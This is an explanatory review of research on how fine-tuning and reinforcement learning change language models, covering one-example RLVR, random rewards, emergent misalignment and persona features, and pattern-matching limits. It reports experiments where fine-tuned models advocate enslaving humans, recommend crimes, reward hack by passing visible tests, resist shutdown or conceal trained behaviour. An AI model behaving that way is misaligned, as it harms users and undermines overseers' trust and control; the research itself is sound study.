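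Training on one geometry problem raised the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on one algebra problem was nearly as effective, giving 72.8% and 35.0%.

In the algebra problem, the pressure P of the wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A and the cube of the wind speed V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, which gives k = 1/256. The task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. Substituting these values gives V³ = 2048, so V is about 12.7 miles per hour.

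Before any training, 57.8% of the base model's attempts at this problem ended in the correct answer, 12.7 or 12.70. The dataset's stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong, and the base model gave it only 6.3% of the time. So Wang and colleagues were mostly rewarding the model for a small mistake on a problem it could already nearly solve. When they corrected the stored answer to 12.7, the results were about the same, so the problem probably taught the model little mathematics.

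The model trained on only one example, but the amount of training was large. Each step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, so 2,000 steps came to about two million attempts. The model was solving the problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. The average over the six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem.

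By step 1,860, the model's reasoning about the sail had become a mixture of correct working and gibberish in several languages. Its solutions to test problems were still readable, and it got 74% of MATH500 right. Wang and colleagues suggest that the single problem acts as a check while the model tries out new ways of writing, since any change that spoils the answer lowers the reward. Their evidence is that scores improved little after step 150 when they removed a part of the training that encourages varied output. They leave a full explanation to later work.

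The choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. A problem with a wrong stored answer still raised it by 18 points, and one so hard that the model almost never earned a reward raised it by 9. A problem from one area of mathematics did not reliably help most in that area.

All these scores are somewhat too high because they come from the checkpoints that did best on the test benchmarks. The scores for the 1,209 problems are inflated in the same way, so the comparison between one problem and many is less distorted than the size of either gain.

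Results on other models suggest that the gain depends on how much unused ability a model has. The post-trained version of the 1.5-billion-weight model released by Qwen's developers averaged 35.6% on the six benchmarks, so training the base model on one problem had raised its average about as much as the developers' full post-training. When Wang and colleagues trained the developers' version on the sail problem, its average rose only to 37.1%.

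Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, rose from 17.5% to 19.0% after training on one problem and to 19.8% after training on all 1,209. Training on one problem does not always work as well as training on many. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general base model, rose from 2.0% to 15.0% with the sail problem and to 22.0% with the full set.

### How much of the gain was format

Wang and colleagues also checked whether training had only taught the model to put its answers in the right format. They rewarded it for any final answer that the marking program could read, right or wrong. In another run, they gave no reward for answers and trained only with the entropy term, which spreads the model's probabilities more evenly over possible next words. They also put the sail problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, without changing any weights.

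| What Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B received | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Sail problem, rewards for the stored answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Sail problem, rewards for any readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Sail problem, entropy term only, 20 steps | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Sail problem as a worked example in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |

Rewarding format alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the gain in the average. It worked about equally well with all 1,209 problems, so this objection applies as much to ordinary RLVR on this model as to training on one problem.

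In Lyu's experiments, the format problem was that base models often gave the right answer outside the answer box. Here, the problem was that about 40% of the base model's responses to MATH500 ended in repetition, often without any final answer. Another language model checked the full responses for correct answers and found them in only 35.8%, almost the same as the official score. Training on the sail problem therefore did produce more correct answers, but many of them probably came from the model learning to finish its responses.

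The timing of the gains supports this view. By step 60, the share of MATH500 responses with a boxed answer had risen from 59.6% to 97.4%, and accuracy from 36.0% to 69.8%. Over the next 1,800 steps, accuracy rose only another 4.2 points, while the share of boxed answers fell slightly. The later gain may come from better reasoning, and the six-benchmark average has more room for such a gain because it includes harder tests. Rewarding the stored answer instead of any readable answer raised that average by 5.8 points.

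The content of the problem made some difference too. When Wang and colleagues reduced the sail problem to its last step, "Calculate ∛2048", the average reached only 30.0%. They think the full problem works better because it leads the model to try more varied chains of reasoning.

The entropy-only run raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points without any information about which answers were right. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain, too, came mostly from format. With further entropy-only training, the output became random and the score fell to zero. The same method raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score by 7.0 points and the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's by 6.2.

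The worked example is better evidence that the ability was already there. With the sail problem in its prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH500 and from 22.4% to 37.4% on average. Training on the same problem gave 79.2% and 40.2%. So the prompt alone produced about five-sixths of the average gain from training, without changing any weights. But four worked examples from Qwen's official test materials left the average slightly lower than no examples did.

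The gains outside mathematics are much less convincing. After training on the geometry problem, the smaller Qwen model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose from 30.2% to 33.4%. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. When Lyu rescored a different Qwen model on ARC-Challenge with a fairer answer extractor, an apparent gain of 30.6 points shrank to 9.8, so the smaller model's 3.2-point gain could easily be due to how its answers were extracted.

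### Random rewards and remembered problems

If training mostly brings out an ability the model already has, the rewards may not need to be accurate. Wang and colleagues assigned wrong answers to 90% of their 1,209 problems, and the trained model still averaged 31.2%, compared with 35.9% when the answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that when Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, its MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

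The effect was much weaker elsewhere. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics contest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found results similar to the earlier ones. Random rewards also did little for a Qwen model that had already been post-trained.

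One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. When researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark that Qwen could not have seen. This is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a remembered answer also comes from pretraining. But remembered answers don't help with new problems, so it matters whether the training brought out memorised answers or an ability to solve problems.

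The one-problem experiment included a partial check for memorisation, because AIME 2025 took place after the release of the Qwen2.5-Math models. Training on the sail problem raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 6.7% to 15.4% on AIME 2024, but only from 4.6% to 7.1% on AIME 2025. Each contest has 30 problems, so the gain was between two and three problems on AIME 2024 and less than one on AIME 2025. Training on all 1,209 problems gave a similar pattern, with scores of 17.1% on AIME 2024 and 8.3% on AIME 2025. The larger gain on AIME 2024 would be expected if the model remembered some of that year's problems, but the contests are small and may not be equally hard.

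Another explanation involves clipping, which developers usually apply to limit how far each training update can change the model's probabilities. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping favours answers the model already finds likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. It argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly affects how spread out the model's probabilities are, and that more accurate models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers get rewarded by accident. It considers its training data uncontaminated because the data came from sources that Qwen's developers do not list.

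Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards improved performance on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised test questions cannot fully explain such gains. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish versions from throughout its training. One came from the end of the main pretraining run, after 3,896 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens during mid-training, a later stage of text prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen mixture.

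Both checkpoints were trained 16 times on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier checkpoint had written the answers, its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on average and the later checkpoint's by 4.5. When the later checkpoint had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Since the answers and rewards were identical, accidental rewards for wrong answers cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more. The difference must lie in the checkpoints themselves, as one would expect if training brings out abilities that a model already has.

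The best runs improved far more than the average, and in one the later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The average gains, which were modest, are better evidence, because choosing the best of 16 runs by its test score uses information about right answers that the random rewards left out.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and again gave random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23% accuracy. Even naming the task may therefore help to bring out an ability.

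It is hard to judge from a model's initial score how much training can bring out. Two OLMo checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

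## The view that models infer a general trait from narrow examples

The training in those experiments mostly brought out what the researchers wanted, such as complete answers and correct sums. But pretraining data also contains the writing of many liars, cranks and villains, and training can bring out that kind of writing too. According to the second view, a model trained on one narrow kind of behaviour may start to write like the sort of person who behaves that way, and so show that person's other habits, including some the developer never thought of.

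A small calculation shows why this might happen. Let D be a set of training examples in which the answers y₁, y₂ and so on follow the requests x₁, x₂ and so on. The probability that a writer of type t produced them is

P(t | D) ∝ P(t) · P(y₁ | x₁, t) · P(y₂ | x₂, t) · …

where P(t) is how common that type of writer is. Suppose that 98% of the people who answer programming questions are careful, 1.5% are careless and 0.5% are malicious, and that their code has a security hole 5%, 50% and 90% of the time. After ten answers with holes, the probability that the writer is malicious rises from 0.5% to about 99%. But if every request asks for insecure code to show to a class, all three types would supply it, and the answers give no evidence about who is writing.

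The example shows how a model could learn different lessons from the same code depending on the request. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, and the models in the experiments below misbehave much less than 99% of the time.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known case. They fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security hole. One model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on matters unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow flawed examples. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented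 as educational.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then showed, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that code is not essential. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with right and wrong answers to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the right answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

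In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open models, using 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice in each of three areas. They asked each trained model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another language model grade the answers. The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned.

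| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice | Good advice (highest of the three areas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 0.0% |

The 0.4% in the last column is one answer out of 240, so the contrast is far too large to be due to chance. The rates themselves depend on the questions, which come from the original study and tend to elicit bad behaviour.

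Two results count against the view that fine-tuning only wears away a model's earlier safety training, without the model inferring any trait. The good-advice controls involved just as much training but did not make models broadly misaligned. Loss of safety training also can't explain what Wang and colleagues found with a version of GPT-4o that had never had any. Before fine-tuning, that model gave misaligned answers to 7% of their test prompts, mostly in a few narrow areas, and it became broadly misaligned only after training on wrong answers.

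Wear may still play a part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers from a chemistry forum. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The upvoted answers were presumably mostly good chemistry, so they give little reason to infer a bad character.

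The form of the examples matters too. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features linked to misalignment, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from them did. If models inferred a character from content alone, the original documents should have worked at least as well.

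Reinforcement learning can have the same effect with much less information. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and the model became misaligned in several areas. During this training it received only a score for each of its own answers, so it could not have copied a bad character from someone else's text. Most of the misalignment must have come from what the model already contained.

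### Bird names and sports teams

The inferred trait need not be harmful. In later work from 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to give bird names from the nineteenth century, and the models began to act as if they were living in that century. This is good evidence for the second view, because a loss of safety training might make a model rude or dangerous but would hardly explain this behaviour.

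Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether training a model to prefer a region's sports teams would also shift its politics towards that region's. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples in which its favourite team came from the American South, and another on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Each model then answered nine political questions, such as how much it supported abortion or immigration, on a scale from 0 to 9.

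The political answers changed, but in much the same way in both models. Both supported the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, more than the original model did, and both also supported abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model almost always gave gay marriage a 9, while both trained models occasionally gave it a 1. Their explanations were often muddled. For example, the coastal model explained a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

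Since opposite lessons had such similar effects, the cause was probably something the two sets of examples shared. Terry suggests that the models either learned to state opinions, which the original model usually says it doesn't have, or became less coherent. Training a third copy on an unrelated preference, such as favourite colours, would have helped to show whether sport mattered.

The calculation above can account for the difference from the bird names, since few people today use bird names from the nineteenth century but many liberals support Southern teams. However, this explanation is easy to give once the results are known. A useful theory would let a developer predict which datasets will have broad effects, and at present people are bad at this.

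Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automatic search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They collected 6,575 such datasets, most with about 150 examples, for eight behaviours such as recommending self-harm and resisting shutdown. They then showed 64 datasets to machine-learning researchers. In 63% of trials, the researchers correctly picked the behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

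The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so developers may be better at predicting the effects of ordinary data. Still, Ye and colleagues cite an accidental case reported by Anthropic, in which a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest.

### Models that describe what they were trained to do

If training gives a model a general trait, the model might be able to describe it. Betley and colleagues had already tested this on models fine-tuned to take risks or to write insecure code. No training example described the behaviour, yet the models could describe it afterwards, for example with the statement "The code I write is insecure". This is a simple case of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from information that was in the training data but is not in the prompt.

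In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of themselves change when their behaviour does. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and other copies on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Then they trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves.

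| Training, average of three model sizes | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Self-rated harmfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models' self-ratings rose and fell with the harmfulness of their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.79 across all 15 models, including the originals. But after the second round of training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by about three-quarters, while their harmfulness fell by only two-fifths. The self-ratings alone would therefore overstate how much that training had repaired the models.

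The trivia models may also call themselves evil because they were trained to give wrong answers and "good" was the right answer before. On multiple-choice questions about what they would prefer to do, the trivia models chose the harmful option 92% of the time and the code models only 19%, which fits a general habit of picking the wrong option. The code models' self-ratings are better evidence, because their training did not involve answering questions wrongly.

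Self-description can also be trained directly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in many copies of a model and trained one small set of extra weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. These weights also worked on copies trained in very different ways, including some that conceal what they were trained to do. So a fine-tuned model can contain usable information about its own behaviour that it does not report unprompted.

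### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the trait inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They recorded this activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked out 1,000 features that had become more active. Strengthening some of these features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.

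The feature with the strongest effect is, in ordinary text, most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. The team called it the toxic persona. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

This suggests how narrow training could change a model's behaviour more broadly. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, including a feature for a malicious character that the model already has from pretraining. That character also lies and recommends crimes, so the model does too. Some of the misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

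Results from retraining fit this account. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove almost all of the broad misbehaviour. Retraining on good health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But by the end, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that the broad trait and the narrow habit are partly separate.

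Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to make an assistant "uncensored" or "evil". When they strengthened it, the model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most almost never had such an effect.

In their results, the features that rose most during fine-tuning were not the ones that caused the most misbehaviour when strengthened, and most of those that rose had nothing to do with harm. If fine-tuning worked mainly by strengthening a bad character, one would expect the features that rose most to cause the most misbehaviour. Strengthening a feature shows that it can cause misbehaviour, but not that fine-tuning causes misbehaviour through it.

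### Why the broad lesson may be easier to learn

Training a model on bad financial advice could in principle make it bad only at finance, but it would then have to recognise financial questions and treat them differently from everything else. Being bad at everything requires no such distinction, so a simpler change to the model's weights might be enough. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 and found that the general solution, being bad at everything, was easier to reach on measures of efficiency and stability.

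Zhang and colleagues tried to reach the narrow solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and looked for runs that learned the advice at least as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. On their larger sets of test questions, the largest such improvement was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. This is weak evidence that the narrow solution is hard to find, because they tried one model and one dataset and changed only the schedule.

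The narrow solution does seem to exist, at least when the lesson is tied to a particular prompt. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the system prompt, a fixed instruction that comes before the user's message, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a description of a character. They mention a case at OpenAI where training rewarded metaphors about creatures under a prompt for a nerdy character, but the chatbot then began to mention goblins under other prompts too.

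They measured how narrow a lesson stays by subtracting the average rate of the behaviour under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt:

Δ = B(training prompt) − average of B(other prompts)

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a difference (Δ) of 16.6 points. When training also penalised changes to the model's behaviour with no system prompt, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%, and Δ rose to 56.5 points. With the penalty, the model learned the behaviour at least as well, and the behaviour was mostly limited to the training prompt.

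One proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona, roughly the helpful assistant that answers when there is no system prompt, and that this persona also influences how the model plays other characters. If the training prompt brings out a character close to the default, training changes the default and the lesson generalises widely. If it brings out a very different character, the lesson tends to stay with that character.

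One study trained 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two starting models. Before training, it measured how far the starting model's internal activity under each prompt was from its activity under the default prompt. Models trained under more distant prompts tended to generalise more narrowly, with an average correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The strength of the correlation varied between behaviours, and the study does not claim that distance can predict exactly how far any one lesson will spread.

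Earlier training also made behaviours taught later spread further. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then to be sycophantic under a character prompt, Δ for sycophancy was 7.4 points instead of 20.7. The drop was larger when both stages taught the same behaviour, from 63.5 to 4.8 points for goblins, but that is less surprising because the model had already learned to mention goblins everywhere.

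The next experiment was an attempt to cause the effect directly, by training a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no prompt. Afterwards, Δ fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. But a control that trained two unrelated characters to resemble each other also reduced Δ for sycophancy, to 16.9 points, so some of that drop may come from extra training of any kind. For reward hacking, the same control raised Δ to 26.0, so extra training alone does not explain the drop there.

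### Uneven spread

A fine-tuned model behaves worse on some kinds of question than on others. In the training-schedule runs on financial advice, Zhang and colleagues scored answers for harmlessness, where 100 is best. The average was about 68 on ordinary user questions, 48 on the questions from the original study and 22 on questions designed to provoke harm. This variation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has simply become a different person, although people also behave differently when provoked.

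Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions. The method is of limited use as a warning because it first needs scores from the fine-tuned model on some of the questions.

They also found that the more similar the model's internal activity was on a test question and the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed its activity on both. This suggests a more ordinary explanation, in which what the model learns from some questions carries over to others it represents similarly. Both explanations can be true, since a persona may be one of the things that questions have in common. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models with 32 billion weights, so the findings may not hold for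 other models.

The amount of spread also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in models with more than 200 billion weights, but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. Yet Vetter and colleagues trained four models with 27 billion weights or fewer, and all four became misaligned. The two studies used different tests, so the size at which misalignment appears probably depends on the test.

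The effect of pretraining is harder to predict. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Some became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly between checkpoints. Similarly, the two OLMo checkpoints started with equal scores but gained very different amounts from the same training.

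Mixing in ordinary examples can weaken the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one became notably misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. But Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when just 25% of the health answers in the training data were wrong, whereas for code it appeared at 75%.

Some traits spread more readily than others, but the spread is partly predictable. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained in one area to flatter users or make things up also did so strongly in other areas, while models trained on an "evil" character showed that character more weakly outside the training area. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often five models showed a trained persona inside and outside the training area. On a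 scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the results for all five fell roughly on one line, though predictions for a new model were more accurate in some areas than in others.

### Teaching a good character on purpose

If training a model on bad advice about cars can make it malicious, training it to behave well in one area might improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested this at OpenAI. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model turn them into realistic conversations. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits.

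The new model did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 safety and helpfulness tests that were not part of the training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

One model was trained only on conversations about health, which made it the cleanest test of how far the effects of training spread. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, including some that had little to do with health. In one of these, the model was given coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, and its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its gain on a general test of misalignment was small enough to be due to chance.

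The conversations alone did not produce the improvement, because none of the main tests improved significantly when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The model trained with the original reward refused more often, with refusals on the safety tests rising from 13.2% to 23.9%, which could make it look better behaved. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when they compared only questions that both the old and new models answered.

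It also scored higher on some tests of ability, solving 30.5% of a set of software engineering tasks compared with 23.4%. The traits have no obvious connection to fixing software, so some of the gain elsewhere may also come from a general improvement. And 5% of a large company's reinforcement learning could still be a large number of examples.

Developers can also explain the character to the model instead of only rewarding it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing it examples of good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. In a longer account, Anthropic argues that documents suit this purpose because they can discuss values at length without the back-and-forth of a conversation.

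Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed directly how such documents change what a model infers. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained models on invented documents about a specification, a text that sets out how the model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning ended up with different values because their documents described different specifications. In the calculation above, the documents changed P(t), the starting probability of each character, so the same examples led the model to infer a different character.

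The documents' content also mattered. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, specifications that explained the values behind their rules worked better than lists of rules. Models given only the rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful behaviour, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible act that a rule forbade. Li and colleagues studied only one form of misalignment and have not tested whether the values survive later reinforcement learning.

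## The view that models reuse familiar patterns and fail on unfamiliar ones

On the third view, a model matches each new problem to patterns from its training and adapts the closest ones, which looks like reasoning as long as the patterns fit. Sceptics who hold this view can accept most of the evidence for the other two. A villain's habits and an unused ability in mathematics both come from the pretraining text, so neither shows that a model can handle a problem the text doesn't cover.

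Sceptics look at how a model's performance changes as problems become less like its training text, because success on familiar problems may not distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. Suppose a model that reasons and a model that matches patterns would both solve 95% of problems that resemble the training text. A correct answer to one of these problems would not help to identify which model wrote it. On problems far from the training text, the reasoning model might still solve 90% and the pattern-matching model only 10%, so a correct answer there would be nine times as likely to come from the reasoning model.

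Supporters of this view don't have to claim that models memorise answers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They think models can match quite abstract patterns of steps and still not reason in this sense. Including abstract patterns makes the view more plausible but harder to test, because a pattern abstract enough to fit every problem of a certain kind is a method for solving them. The view only makes a prediction if its supporters say in advance which problems are unfamiliar.

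In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet used a similar idea to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or roughly how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to become good at a range of new tasks. If two students both score 90% on an exam, one after 10 hours of study and the other after 1,000, they have the same skill, but the first acquired it more efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on the definition, quotes Chollet as calling intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process". By this definition, a language model's high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much similar material it trained on.

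### Letter puzzles without pretraining

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided that uncertainty by training models from scratch on puzzles they had made. Each puzzle gives a string of letters and operations to apply to it. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model writes out the intermediate string as its chain of thought and then gives the answer.

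Zhao and colleagues found that models solved every puzzle that used a pair of operations from the training data. They then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth. These models had seen both operations in the fourth pair many times, but only 0.01% of their full responses were correct. When the test also involved an operation that was missing from the training data, none were correct.

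On the missing pair, the models wrote the correct reasoning every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the reverse order always wrote the wrong steps but still gave the right answer every time, because both orders produce the same result. These errors suggest that the models were reproducing a familiar sequence, with little connection between the steps and the answer.

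Other changes to the puzzles also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to make four. Inserting a meaningless symbol into the question lowered accuracy, especially when the symbol was in the string or the names of the operations.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. It says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

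test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible penalty for one answer, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the test and training distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, B is 1. A pair of operations that never appears in training has a Δ of 1, so the theorem only limits the error rate to at most 2 plus a little more. This is true of any model, because no error rate can exceed 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a model will succeed or fail on unfamiliar puzzles, and the evidence for failure has to come from the experiments.

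The design is unusually clean because the researchers knew everything the models had seen. But the models had seen very little, and they could hardly learn from two operations in three combinations that operations can be combined freely. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on recipes, proofs and computer programs that apply many procedures in many orders. The failures were also easy to repair, since adding about 1.5 examples of the new kind for every 10,000 training examples was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly.

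Size alone probably doesn't explain the failures. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 62,000 to 3 billion weights, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning them on the puzzles. But even a large model can become narrow when it is fine-tuned on one kind of text, like the one trained on chess games that then wrote almost nothing else. The experiments show only that a chain of thought can be imitation, not that it always is.

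### School problems with new numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for similar failures in ordinary language models. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31.

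They also made the problems longer. In one version, the price per minute drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. Another version keeps that change and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost down to $18. The table gives the results for four of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added |
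|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B (tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

The longer problems are harder for anyone, so some drop in accuracy is expected. But Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell by more with each added clause. If a model had the same probability of getting each step right, every extra step would lower its accuracy by slightly less than the one before, but Gemma's accuracy fell 11 points with the first added clause and 26 more with the second. However, they acknowledge that an added clause may require more than one extra step. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, barely fell.

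They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It got slightly better at new problems with one added clause and worse at problems with two. The model clearly failed to generalise from fine-tuning, though this is only one model.

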